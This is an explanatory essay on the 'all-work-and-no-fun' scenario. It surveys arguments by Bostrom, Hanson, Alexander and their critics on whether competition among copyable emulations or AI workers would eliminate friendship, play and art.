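# Post-human economies in which efficiency displaces friendship, play and art

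## The scenario and the ideas behind it

The "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario is a possible long-run future in which economic competition produces enormous wealth but leaves the people who produce it with no life outside their work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined workers toiling without pause at drab, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". These workers might well be conscious, but their world would lack most of what people now live for, including friendship, love and sex, parenting, humour and conversation, games, sport and dancing, food and drink, art and literature, philosophy and scientific discovery. Bostrom suggests that humans enjoy such things because a taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and he worries that it may one day stop helping.

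The items on the list are non-instrumental activities, meaning that people do them for their own sake, whatever else they bring about. Many such activities also have instrumental value, which is the value a thing has as a means to something else. A weekly football match among colleagues, for example, keeps the players fit and perhaps helps them get on at the office, but most of them would still turn up if a pill kept them just as fit, because they like playing. A firm competing with others gains from the players' fitness and teamwork, not from their enjoyment. Once a pill can provide those benefits more cheaply, the firm has no economic reason to keep the match, though the players value it as much as before. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, similarly says that humans and other primates presumably play because playing was once adaptive, and that nobody can guarantee that the adaptive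 activities of the future will be ones we would care about.

### How an economy could get there

Most versions of the scenario concern a post-human economy, whose inhabitants are descended from humans or created by them, but differ so much in body or mind that present human limits no longer apply. The inhabitants who get the most attention are emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Older texts call them uploads. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software then assembles the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a powerful computer runs a model of the whole. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which engineers can do without knowing how the program works,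 provided they understand the language it is written in. Emulation might therefore become possible before anyone understands the larger organisation of the brain.

Wages depend on how quickly emulations can multiply. A copy of a trained adult is ready for work at once, without the years of care and schooling a human child needs before it can earn a living. The same is true of AI systems, and much of the argument applies to them too. In this report, a "digital worker" is any emulation or AI system that does paid work and can copy itself or be copied by its owner.

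A subsistence wage is pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker alive or, for a digital worker, running. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never rise above it for long. In Bostrom's retelling of the argument in *The Future of Humanity*, better conditions let more children survive, and the larger population pushes incomes back down. Malthus was wrong about the next two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. When Bostrom was writing in 2009, world output had been growing at about 3 percent a year and population at just over 1 percent.

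Cheap copying could undo that. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who will agree to a new copy of herself whenever the copy would find its life worth living. Another copy makes sense as long as contract law pays more than the copy needs, including repayments on the loan that bought its hardware. The copying stops only when the wage has fallen close to the least she will accept. Even a few such lawyers would lower pay across the profession and put many of their colleagues out of work, although the total number of contract lawyers would rise. Living standards have a floor, because below some level a worker produces too little to pay for even that level. Near the floor, she can justify an evening with friends only by the work it lets her do the next day.

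Competitive selection is the process by which agents, firms or practices that gain more resources become a larger share of the whole. It does not require genes or death. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, described the mechanism in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. When one group adopts a practice that gives it an advantage, everyone else must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

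Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, finds a precedent in the rise of farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if anyone could have offered them the choice. He presents this account only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Farmers still sang, feasted and fell in love, so even if he is right, the precedent shows competition making lives harder but not removing friendship, play and art from them.

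### What kind of disaster it would be

Unlike more familiar dystopias, this scenario does not require anyone to die. Bostrom defines "eudaemonic agents" as those that are conscious and do some things for their own sake. He allows that their numbers might never fall, even as their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. He would still call that a disaster, because their more single-minded competitors would be using up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

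No one has to plan this outcome. The rulers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* want the society they have, but Assadi is interested in what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls dangers of this type structural risks and compares them to the effects of the combustion engine. The engine brought urban sprawl and climate change, among other things, and it is hard to blame either on the negligence or malice of any particular person.

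In the all-work-and-no-fun world, output keeps growing and technology keeps improving, so by the usual measures it would be a great success. Its inhabitants might be machines, but Bostrom does not object to that, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. These inhabitants are still conscious and can be bored, unlike those in his second and bleaker scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", in which emulations hand over one mental function after another to specialised software until no conscious being remains.

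Bostrom counts outcomes like these among existential risks, which he defines as risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If the drudgery scenario qualifies, it does so under the second condition. He sorts existential disasters into four kinds. A "bang" is sudden extinction, and a "crunch" is a future in which humanity survives but never reaches a post-human stage. In a "shriek", humanity reaches that stage only in some very narrow form, such as a world built to the taste of one egoist. In a "whimper", a post-human civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a minuscule part of what it could have had. Endless drudgery would be a whimper. Bostrom is less sure about the milder case in which near-perfect property rights let less competitive agents keep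 what they own. He says that whether this counts depends on how much potential is wasted.

Whether this scenario counts as an existential catastrophe may depend on how the term is defined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and discusses whether to frame them in terms of lost potential or lost expected value. A civilisation of tireless workers might keep every resource and skill it would need to live well, yet never do so. One could say that its potential was intact but unused, even though its expected value would have collapsed, at least if the workers' lives are as poor as Bostrom supposes. Assadi declines to say how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and argues only that it might plausibly amount to an existential catastrophe.

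Bostrom uses the scenario to challenge the "Panglossian" belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture so far, will go on producing things worth having. He says explicitly that he does not claim the scenario will happen. He thinks there is no strong reason for or against assuming that future conditions will select against what people value.

### History of the idea

The complaint that an efficient economy makes human life emptier is much older than computers. In manuscripts he wrote in Paris in 1844, Karl Marx argued that capitalism turns work, which he thought should express human powers, into a mere means of staying alive. He called this alienation, meaning that people are separated from their work, its product, their human capacities and one another. Marx blamed capitalism in particular, while the writers who revived the worry in the 1990s drew on economics and evolutionary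 theory and blamed competition of any kind.

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* already contains most of the mechanism. He assumed that human-level AI would be so hard to design that emulations would arrive first. Wages would then fall, and the emulations who spread would be descended from the few people willing to work for the least, who "value life even when life is hard". He expected that over many rounds of copying they would give up "frills", meaning consumption that does not pay for itself in long-term productivity.

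Yet he said the prospect excited him. He expected that total wealth would rise, and that ordinary humans with a stake in the firms that lent to emulations could stop working and still grow richer. He thought the emulations would also have got what they wanted, since they would have preferred many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. If politicians had to do something, he advised them to tax copying rather than ban it.

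Bostrom, who cites the essay and thanks Hanson for comments, kept the economics and drew a far darker conclusion. He circulated a draft in May 2001 and published an outline the next year as an appendix to *Existential Risks*. In the outline, the losers are "hobbyists", agents who spend part of their resources on unproductive pursuits. By 2004 he was calling them eudaemonic agents and arguing that, if competition turned out to work against them, only a singleton could save them. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code so widely held that it enforced itself.

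Hanson (2016) then expanded his essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, about the society that emulations, or "ems", would create. They live in a few dense, hot cities and spend most of their time working, because their wages are near subsistence. Most are temporary copies, due for deletion after a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson's emulations still have love, friendship, sex and rituals, and enjoy good company in their leisure time.

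Econlib (2016) published a critique of Hanson's argument that emulations will behave much as humans do because they are copies of humans. Hanson also holds that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, and the critique asks why they would not pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If employers can choose among billions of candidates, the average human's fondness for company is a poor guide to the workers they will end up with, and Hanson's picture holds only if sociable people also make the best workers.

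Dafoe gave the general danger its current name, "value erosion", by which he means a lasting loss of most of the value the future could have had, caused by competition rather than extinction. He started from the race between AI companies and between countries, which have reason to skimp on safety because it slows them down. He observed that the same pressure applies to anything people value that reduces their performance. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Losing these would be much less severe than losing friendship, and the dispute is over how far the pressure would go. He cites Bostrom's paper and Hanson's book as earlier treatments, and adds in a note that Hanson tends not to emphasize this side of his scenario.

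Two years later, in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) answered the objection that technology and competition have so far left people better off. He replied that farming did not obviously improve people's lives. Industry did, but arguably because machines made human labour more valuable and because rich, powerful states came to need educated and free citizens, a need that AI could end.

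### Where the writers disagree

If play, friendship and art make people more inventive or better at trusting one another, competition will preserve them and the scenario will not occur. Bostrom thinks we cannot assume this.

Those who do see a danger disagree about its cause. Some blame competition itself, which would put pressure on emulations, firms and states under any economic system that let them compete. Marx blamed capitalism, in which case a different way of organising production might remove the danger.

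The workers might not be badly off, even though the word "drudgery" suggests misery. Selection might just as easily favour workers who love what they do, and Assadi lists more joy in their work among the traits that competition could breed into digital minds. It is harder to say what a worker who loves the job but has no friends is missing, or whether anyone should mind on that worker's behalf.

The last dispute is over prevention. Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, restrain competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or military technology that favours defence so heavily that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. He warns that attempts to stop value erosion may fail or increase other risks. Bostrom is interested in a singleton but concedes that creating one could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

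## The view that competition removes whatever does not pay

Bostrom's 2004 argument begins with how people have children now. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs, but very few people do either. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though, as Bostrom notes, welfare programmes would provide for any they could not. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium because human tastes formed under older conditions and do not maximise anyone's number of descendants under present ones.

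He does not think such a gap would last if technology and society stood still. People might come to want descendants for their own sake or develop an aversion to contraception, or a culture of large families might spread before genes had time to change. He mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and averaged nine children per woman. Small families are one reason why so many people now have free evenings and weekends, so closing the gap would threaten that leisure.

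### Why incomes might fall to subsistence

Bostrom thinks Malthus has been wrong for two centuries because two limits kept population growing more slowly than output. People want fewer children than they could have, and human reproduction is slow, since a couple can produce only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Copying emulations would remove the second limit, and he thinks their number could double in days.

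Most emulations might have no wish to copy themselves, since they would start out with human tastes, but a few enthusiasts would be enough to produce a majority. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up leisure to do it. Suppose one emulation in a million does this, and the number of her copies doubles every week while everyone else's numbers stay the same. As long as she can get the hardware, her copies will outnumber the rest within five months.

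Expansion into space would not solve the problem. Bostrom observes in a note that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate of about *t*², where *t* is the time since it set out. This is because its frontier is the surface of a sphere. Its total resources would grow with *t*³, but unrestrained copying grows exponentially, like *e*ᵗ. Between the first year and the thirtieth, the rate would grow 900-fold and the total 27,000-fold. A single worker whose line doubles once a year, which is very slow for software, would have more than a billion copies after thirty years, far too many for even the total to keep up with.

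For the same reason, Bostrom says, a government that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Without a limit, incomes end up near subsistence, as they did for Hanson's contract lawyer, even in a booming economy.

Once incomes are that low, how an agent spends its last few credits determines whether its number of copies grows or shrinks. If one agent buys more hardware and another buys dancing lessons, the first will have more copies and more income than the second the next year, unless the lessons earn back their cost.

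### A working day at the subsistence wage

Suppose a digital worker costs 16 credits a day to run, and her rivals work 16 hours a day. If an hour's work pays 2 credits, each rival earns 32 credits and has 16 left over, enough to run another copy. The copies look for work too, which lowers the wage until it reaches 1 credit an hour, when 16 hours of work just cover the running cost. A worker who keeps four of those hours for her friends then earns only 12 credits, so the owner of the hardware switches her off because she is 4 credits short.

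She can save herself if the time with her friends makes her better at her job. If employers pay by output and rest raises her hourly output by a third, her 12 hours are worth 16 of anyone else's, so she earns 16 credits and stays on. In general, if her rivals work *H* hours and she works *h*, she must produce at least *H*/*h* times as much per hour as they do. A 15-hour day requires about 7 percent more output per hour, and an eight-hour day requires twice as much.

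Suppose rest does more for her than that and raises her hourly output by half. She then does 18 hours' worth of work in 12, and employers start copying her instead of the long-hours workers. The price of what used to be an hour's work falls to about 0.89 credits, so a 16-hour worker earns just over 14 credits and cannot cover her costs. Competition at the subsistence wage therefore favours whatever working day yields the most output per credit of running cost, and free time survives if that day includes some.

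Leisure that refreshes workers survives only while nothing cheaper refreshes them as well. If two hours of dreamless sleep refresh a worker as well as four hours with friends, a worker who sleeps will undercut one who socialises. Copying might make even the sleep unnecessary. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), includes among his points that it will often be convenient to copy an emulation and turn the copy off later. An employer could save an emulated worker's state on the morning she came back from holiday, then run a new copy from that file each working day and delete it at the end, so that one holiday would be enough for any number of working days.

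A worker can also keep her free time if the wage stays above her running costs, or if she has other income. At 2 credits an hour, eight hours of work cover her running costs for the day, but the wage will stay that high only if somebody limits the number of copies. If her savings bring in 4 credits a day, she can work 12 hours at the subsistence wage for as long as the savings last.

She need not live in squalor. In the discussion under the reading guide, Hanson pointed out that poor emulations need never feel hunger, cold or sickness, and that their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who cared only about work. Hanson agreed that the luxury could not be too distracting, but saw no difficulty in that. He is probably right about the surroundings, since a simulated palace may need little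 more computing than a simulated shed. But an hour of conversation uses as much computing as an hour of contract law and earns nothing.

### Two ways of losing

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the single-minded workers gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, and the eudaemonic agents die out. This usually happens in nature when two species live on the same resources and one uses them more efficiently. It also happens to the 12-hour worker who has no savings.

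The worker with savings may live forever, but she can't afford to copy herself, so workers like her become a smaller share of the population as others multiply. If a thousand workers like her stay constant in number while a thousand single-minded workers double in number every year as the economy expands, her group will be about 0.1% of the population after ten years, even if none of its members has died.

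Bostrom considers even this a disaster because of the better lives that never get lived, and he compares the single-minded agents to a fire. Property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already have, but unowned resources will go to whoever reaches them first, and the more efficient agents will tend to get there first. Bostrom's judgement gives great weight to good lives that never come into existence. Someone who cares mainly about those who do exist might feel that things had gone tolerably well, since the thousand survivors still dance and see their friends.

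Bostrom doubts that these survivors could keep their property forever against neighbours who grow richer and more powerful every year. But he does not think their extinction is certain, even in open conflict, because some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance. They would then be secure if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance.

Bostrom argues that being fitter does not entitle agents to take over the world. Some people may feel that it does, so he asks them to imagine a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would be the fitter organisms, but nobody would think the result was good.

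The same selection would operate between countries as between workers. A country that protected its citizens' free time, even though this lowered output, would slowly fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might cut back free time in advance, before any rival had overtaken the country.

### The mindless outsourcers

The companion scenario starts from the same emulations, but here competition breaks their minds into separate parts. Neuroscientists learn to isolate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which encourages everyone to adopt the standard. An emulation then notices that a specialist firm can do its accounts more cheaply than it can. It goes on to hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an "executive-module"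 to scan its goals and run its personal life. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking lose their place in the economy. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans as a hobby.

Each of these purchases makes sense to the emulation that makes it, and no one ever decides to abolish consciousness. But if the modules are not conscious, there is nobody left for them to work for after the last purchase.

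One uncertain assumption behind this scenario is that a mind can be split into modules that are useful separately. Bostrom suggests that a mathematics module may have to fit the particular language module it works with, and both may have to fit the executive module. In that case, the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to count on this. Minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and software could copy its parts at will and send large amounts of data directly from one mind to another.

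The other assumption is that the modules can do this work without being conscious. Nobody knows whether that is true. If any system capable of managing a person's affairs is conscious, outsourcing would change who is conscious but would not eliminate consciousness.

Complexity alone would not make the outcome worthwhile. Bostrom points to companies and nation states, which are very complex and contain people, but which we usually value only for what they do for those people. He thinks a society made up entirely of such things, which he called a "Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence*, would be in a sense uninhabited, no matter how much it produced.

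In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander took up this image and tried to picture the economy in which the process ends. Its agents might be tiny and extremely fast, and act almost entirely by reflex, because any agent that departed from the most profitable action would soon disappear. To an outsider, the economy would look more like an unfamiliar branch of physics than like trade. Alexander's one faint hope was that patterns in the economic activity might start to copy themselves, evolve and eventually become conscious, much as life arose from chemistry. He warned readers that the second half of the post was closer to science fiction than to argument.

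### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom offers all this only as a possibility, to challenge the "Panglossian" view that evolution can be trusted to lead to good outcomes. He argues that the past supports this view less than it seems to.

Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on a long record of progress. We would see such a record whether progress was likely or a fluke, so we cannot tell which it was from the record's existence alone. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the trend might not continue under new conditions.

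This reasoning doesn't support pessimism either. Bostrom argues only that drudgery might be the most productive way to live. He allows that humour and music might survive as displays of fitness that use up resources, like a peacock's tail, though he would not rely on it. He likewise proposes his remedies for use if the bad outcome proves to be the default. If his premises about copying hold, he establishes the narrower point that in a crowded economy of minds that copy freely, an activity survives only if it earns enough to support itself or someone protects it.

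In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) compared humanity's prospects to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. The lost material included instructions for a protein coat, which a virus needs in the wild but not in the dish.

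Kaj Sotala suggests that many human traits are like the protein coat. We have separate minds because we cannot yet join our brains, and we do much of our own thinking because we cannot yet hand it all to machines. Employers must accept workers who want friends and holidays because they cannot copy only the workers who suit them best. He expects these traits to disappear as technology removes the constraints, and he doubts that anyone will manage to prevent it.

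The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove traits when only one quality counts. But only one quality counted because Spiegelman supplied everything else the RNA needed. An economy would have to resemble his experiment quite closely for human traits to disappear as the protein coat did.

### Alexander's general principle

The best-known argument that competition might remove whatever gives no competitive advantage is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay published in July 2014 (Alexander, 2014). The title refers to Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The essay starts with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate the system, but it continues because each expects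 the others to enforce it.

He admits that this is contrived, and offers an example about money. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter solves the problem for $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve turns his filter off. He makes $999, the others make $699, and they begin to copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve makes $600, less than he made when everyone filtered. The farmers who still run their filters make $300, and each would earn more by stopping too.

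In another example, closer to Bostrom's, the first rats to reach an island full of food have time to rest and make art. Their descendants fill the island, food runs short, and eventually only the rats that do nothing but eat and compete are left.

Alexander draws a general principle from cases like these. Whenever people compete for one thing, sooner or later someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the others follow or disappear. Afterwards, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process can then repeat with something else they value.

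This argument is broader and looser than Bostrom's. It applies to fish farmers, universities and armies as well as to emulations, and it does not require anyone to copy themselves. But the fish farmers lose money, which is what they were competing for. Only losses like the rats' loss of art resemble the all-work-and-no-fun world.

Plainly, not everything has been lost so far. Alexander thinks that four things have held the process back:

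- **Spare resources.** After a windfall, such as a new island or an industrial revolution, people can afford to do things that do not help them compete. Alexander borrows Hanson's name for our own era, the "dream time".
- **Physical limits.** A slave owner who gives his slaves no food or rest soon gets no work out of them.
- **The need to please people.** Firms have to attract customers and workers, and politicians have to attract voters, so some competition serves what people want.
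- **Coordination.** Governments, guilds, religions and friendships can all punish those who gain at everyone else's expense.

Alexander expects technology to weaken each of these limits on competition. Emulated minds could multiply until they used up all the spare hardware. A slave owner might get more work out of his slaves with a liquid food substitute, a drug that keeps them awake, and a satellite tracker. A coffee plantation that buys picking robots no longer has to offer terms that pickers will accept, and better propaganda could let politicians win votes without doing much for voters. Alexander grants that technology can help coordination as well as harm it, but he worries about markets that no authority can trace or stop, and about a superintelligent AI so powerful that everyone else combined could not restrain it.

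The first two predictions follow fairly directly from the cheap copying and editing of minds. If an emulation's owner can edit out her tiredness, it no longer protects her. The other two are more speculative, because technology also helps customers learn what they are buying and helps governments detect cheating.

Alexander is much more confident than Bostrom about how unrestrained competition would end. In his Slate Star Codex post about Disneyland, he said he was "pretty sure" that harsh Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must remove everything that is not as productive as possible, including love and art. But he thought it more likely that a singleton would prevent such competition from ever arising.

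### Contests that reward more than one thing

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, replied that competition need not destroy everything except the one thing it rewards. What it destroys depends on the kind of contest. His example was elections, in which parties compete on both image and policies. If an attractive enough image can make up for having no policies, parties will eventually drop the policies. But if a party must reach some minimum on both to win, competition will force it to keep both.

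When a digital worker's job requires both effort and a rested mind, extra hours cannot make up for exhaustion, so competition protects her rest, but only the minimum the job requires. If she needs one evening off a week, competition does not protect a second, and she can choose how to spend the first only if every use of it restores her equally well.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes the premise that people are as selfish and isolated as the examples suggest. In the country of electric shocks, a family could agree over dinner that the system is absurd. They would be unlikely to kill each other for saying so, and could quietly pass the idea on to friends. The fish farmers could sign a contract that takes effect only when every farm has signed and that lets a court fine anyone who turns off a filter. If one farmer held out for a bribe, the others could bargain with him or take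 him to court.

Real firms also have to satisfy customers, workers and shareholders, and few face anything like the perfect competition in textbooks. Nintil cites the online payment company PayPal, whose main rival in 1999 was Elon Musk's X.com. Early in 2000 the two companies feared a crash more than they feared each other, so they merged on equal terms. In the same account, many PayPal employees had been working 100-hour weeks to beat X.com, and one of the founders later called this counterproductive. Competition had therefore pushed hours past the point where extra work was useful, at least for a while. The merger ended the contest with X.com, but the new company still had other competitors.

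*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a similar case with real-world examples. Governments are corrupt, but few seize most of their country's wealth. Scientists have poor incentives, yet many have worked together to expose bad statistical methods. If competition were as strong as Alexander fears, one would expect both governments and science to be far worse.

These are good reasons to doubt that present-day economies are close to stripping people of everything they value, though they are less reassuring about emulations. Nintil argues, for example, that a firm that demands very long hours will run out of willing workers and must then offer others better terms or stop growing. That is true when each worker is a separate person, but an employer of emulations could avoid the shortage by copying the first willing applicant a million times.

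Nintil accepts that nobody yet knows how to solve the problems of emulations and badly designed superintelligence, but argues that laws could restrain emulated people as they restrain us. Nintil and Alexander therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Alexander thinks the present is unusually safe and Nintil thinks we are safe unless those technologies arrive.

### From emulations to AI workers

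No one has yet emulated a human brain, but AI systems already do paid work in 2026, and a company can start another copy of one whenever it has the hardware. Some parts of the argument apply to these AI systems at least as well as to emulations, while others hardly apply.

The same reasoning about copying applies to AI systems, except that their operators don't need their consent. Hanson's contract lawyer could refuse when the wage fell too low. An operator has reason to run another copy of an AI system as long as it can cover the cost of chips and electricity. Factories and power stations take years to build, which limits how fast copies can be added but does not change the direction. Since an AI worker usually receives no wage, the price of its work falls towards its running cost. People who sell the same work then have to accept that price or find something else to do.

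The part of the argument about human tastes applies less easily to AI systems than to emulations. Emulations would inherit our fondness for company and our indifference to having as many descendants as possible, and selection would then act on both. Selection also acts on AI systems, because customers decide which ones will run in large numbers, but it starts from dispositions that developers shape through training, not from those of a person.

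An emulation who gives up her friends to keep her job loses something, but an AI system that never had friends or hobbies gives up nothing by working all night. If the system is not conscious, it is doubtful that anything is bad for it. The worked example therefore describes the decline of leisure among emulations, or among AI systems enough like us to want leisure.

Other AI systems could reduce people's share of the world's resources, which is Bostrom's second sense of losing. Whether they would depends largely on who owns the machines. Armstrong thought that an economy powered by workers who were clearly not conscious, and whose creation had harmed nobody, would be no worse than one powered by ordinary machinery, so long as people owned the capital. Bostrom agrees that robots without feelings could leave eudaemonic agents better off, even if the robots owned property and held a growing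 share of the world's resources, provided they increased the total enough.

Bostrom's story of the outsourcers applies only partly to people today. They hand over arithmetic, letters and some of their decisions to AI systems, for much the same reasons that his emulations outsourced their mental work. But a person who stops doing arithmetic keeps the brain that did it and is no less conscious, whereas an emulation could delete the unused parts of its mind to save on hardware.

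## The view that play, friendship and art survive because they are useful

Hanson accepts most of the economics behind Bostrom's fear, including the fall in wages, but he doubts that emulations would give up friendship or joking. He thinks people have such habits because they helped our ancestors compete, and he expects most of them to remain useful. He and Bostrom therefore disagree largely about what makes a worker productive, and whether an employer could get the same work more cheaply without the friendship or joking.

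### Working life in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that technicians can copy a brain and run it at different speeds but cannot redesign it beyond a limited number of "tweaks". Employers therefore have to copy the best human minds largely unchanged. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, though in Paula Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he spoke of "the best few hundred humans". The typical worker would be about as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state today. All the copies of one person form a clan with a single name, such as John.

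Judging by who is most productive today, Hanson predicts that these workers will tend to be married, religious, outgoing and good-natured. Most will have experienced at least 50 years of life. A typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences a full day in less than a minute and a half.

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks. That margin leaves some room for free time. Hanson guesses that emulations will usually work 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week if there are no days off. An emulation that works for 12 hours and runs for 24 must earn twice its hourly running cost in each hour of work. Hanson had found little academic research on people who work 80 hours or more a week, so he asked such readers of his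 blog, Overcoming Bias, which other activities they had cut back.

Short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs do most of the work, though. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day, often does a single task lasting about an hour, and then ends or retires. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but they cannot learn from one job to the next. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson described a plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. In fact, a thousand copies of him went out each day on two-hour jobs, and only one of them lived on to the next day. Together the copies work 2,000 hours for each day of leisure that one of them gets, so about 99 percent of the time they live through is work. When a listener asked how so much leisure could fit with long working hours, Hanson answered that the plumber was "misremembering".

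Workers who are past their best can retire by slowing down, since an emulation at one percent of its old speed costs one percent as much to run. Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100. An emulation with $10 invested at 1 percent can then afford to run at a thousandth of that speed indefinitely. It would experience about a week every twenty years, and would be vulnerable to any war that broke out in the meantime.

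Friendship is fairly secure in this economy because Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams at once. A worker who forgot what her colleagues had told her would annoy them, and copying everyone together avoids this. Where employers want large numbers of similar workers, a team starts together, ends or retires together, and almost never breaks up, and its members socialise mostly with each other. Hanson imagines more group singing than we have now, and plenty of swearing and teasing when the work is hard. Love probably survives too, although emulations do not need sex to reproduce and some might suppress the desire for it. An emulation who liked a copy of another person could find out how earlier copies of himself had got on with copies of her.

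Art is less secure. Hanson thinks human minds are too complex in design for emulations to lose any major capacity entirely, but he says their inclination towards art, sex or parenting might weaken. He also expects them to care less than we do about leisure, travel and variety. But in the talk he pointed out that a larger economy can spend more on art and music, because the cost of making a song does not depend on how many people hear it. A billion emulations might therefore share better music than ours, though very few would make any. Each would still have to pay for her listening time, unless she could listen while she worked.

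### Why animals play

Hanson wrote *Play Will Persist* for readers who thought that a return to subsistence wages would end play. He points out that foragers and farmers played even though they lived near subsistence. Many animals also play, including marsupials, birds, turtles, lizards, fish and some invertebrates, though nearly all animals have had to compete for a bare living.

Hanson suggests that play looks useless partly because it feels useless. Players enter a "magic circle" in which they feel safe and think about having fun, so they are less aware of any purpose than they would be while hunting or building. Yet play takes a lot of energy. Hanson quotes an estimate that young animals spend 2 to 15 percent of their daily calories on it, although the passage cites no study for this.

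Play can also be fatal. The zoologist Robert Harcourt reported in *Animal Behaviour* in 1991 that he had seen southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26. Of those killed, 22 had been playing in shallow tidal pools just before the attack and seemed not to notice other animals fleeing nearby. Hanson reasons that a habit with such serious drawbacks must also bring large benefits, or animals would have lost it.

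To judge from these deaths how much danger play adds, one would also need to know how many of the 76 surviving pups had been playing. If most had, the players were in little more danger than the rest. But Harcourt's observation that the victims looked oblivious does suggest that play adds danger, and biologists often infer from a behavior's dangers that it also has a benefit.

Researchers disagree about which benefits of play matter most, and Hanson lists several candidates. Animals and people can use play to practise familiar skills and stumble on new ones. They can also use it to show loyalty, build trust, learn to coordinate and settle who ranks above whom. People can tease each other about things they would rather not say directly. He sees no reason why any of this should stop being useful to emulations.

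Some of the research Hanson quotes is less encouraging. Many groups of animals have reduced their play or lost it altogether, so selection can remove it. Species that play also tend to have adequate or abundant food, and Hanson notes that people stop playing when they are starving or depressed. Animals in a population that lives near subsistence over the years can still eat well for months at a time, or while they are young and nursing, and they play during those periods. An emulation whose wage just covers her costs has no such period of plenty unless her employer finds it worth paying for one. On the other hand, Hanson's emulations never feel hungry or ill, so they might want to play even when they do not have the time.

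Play would be useless to workers in their fifties if it served only to train the young, but adults of some species play too. For *Quantitative aspects of harbour seal (Phoca vitulina) play*, Renouf and Lawson (1987) filmed a group of harbour seals from the pupping season to the mating season and found that juveniles played only slightly more often than adults. Among South American sea lions, by contrast, only juveniles play-fight. Humans are more like the harbour seals, and Hanson thinks this is because we keep many youthful traits throughout life.

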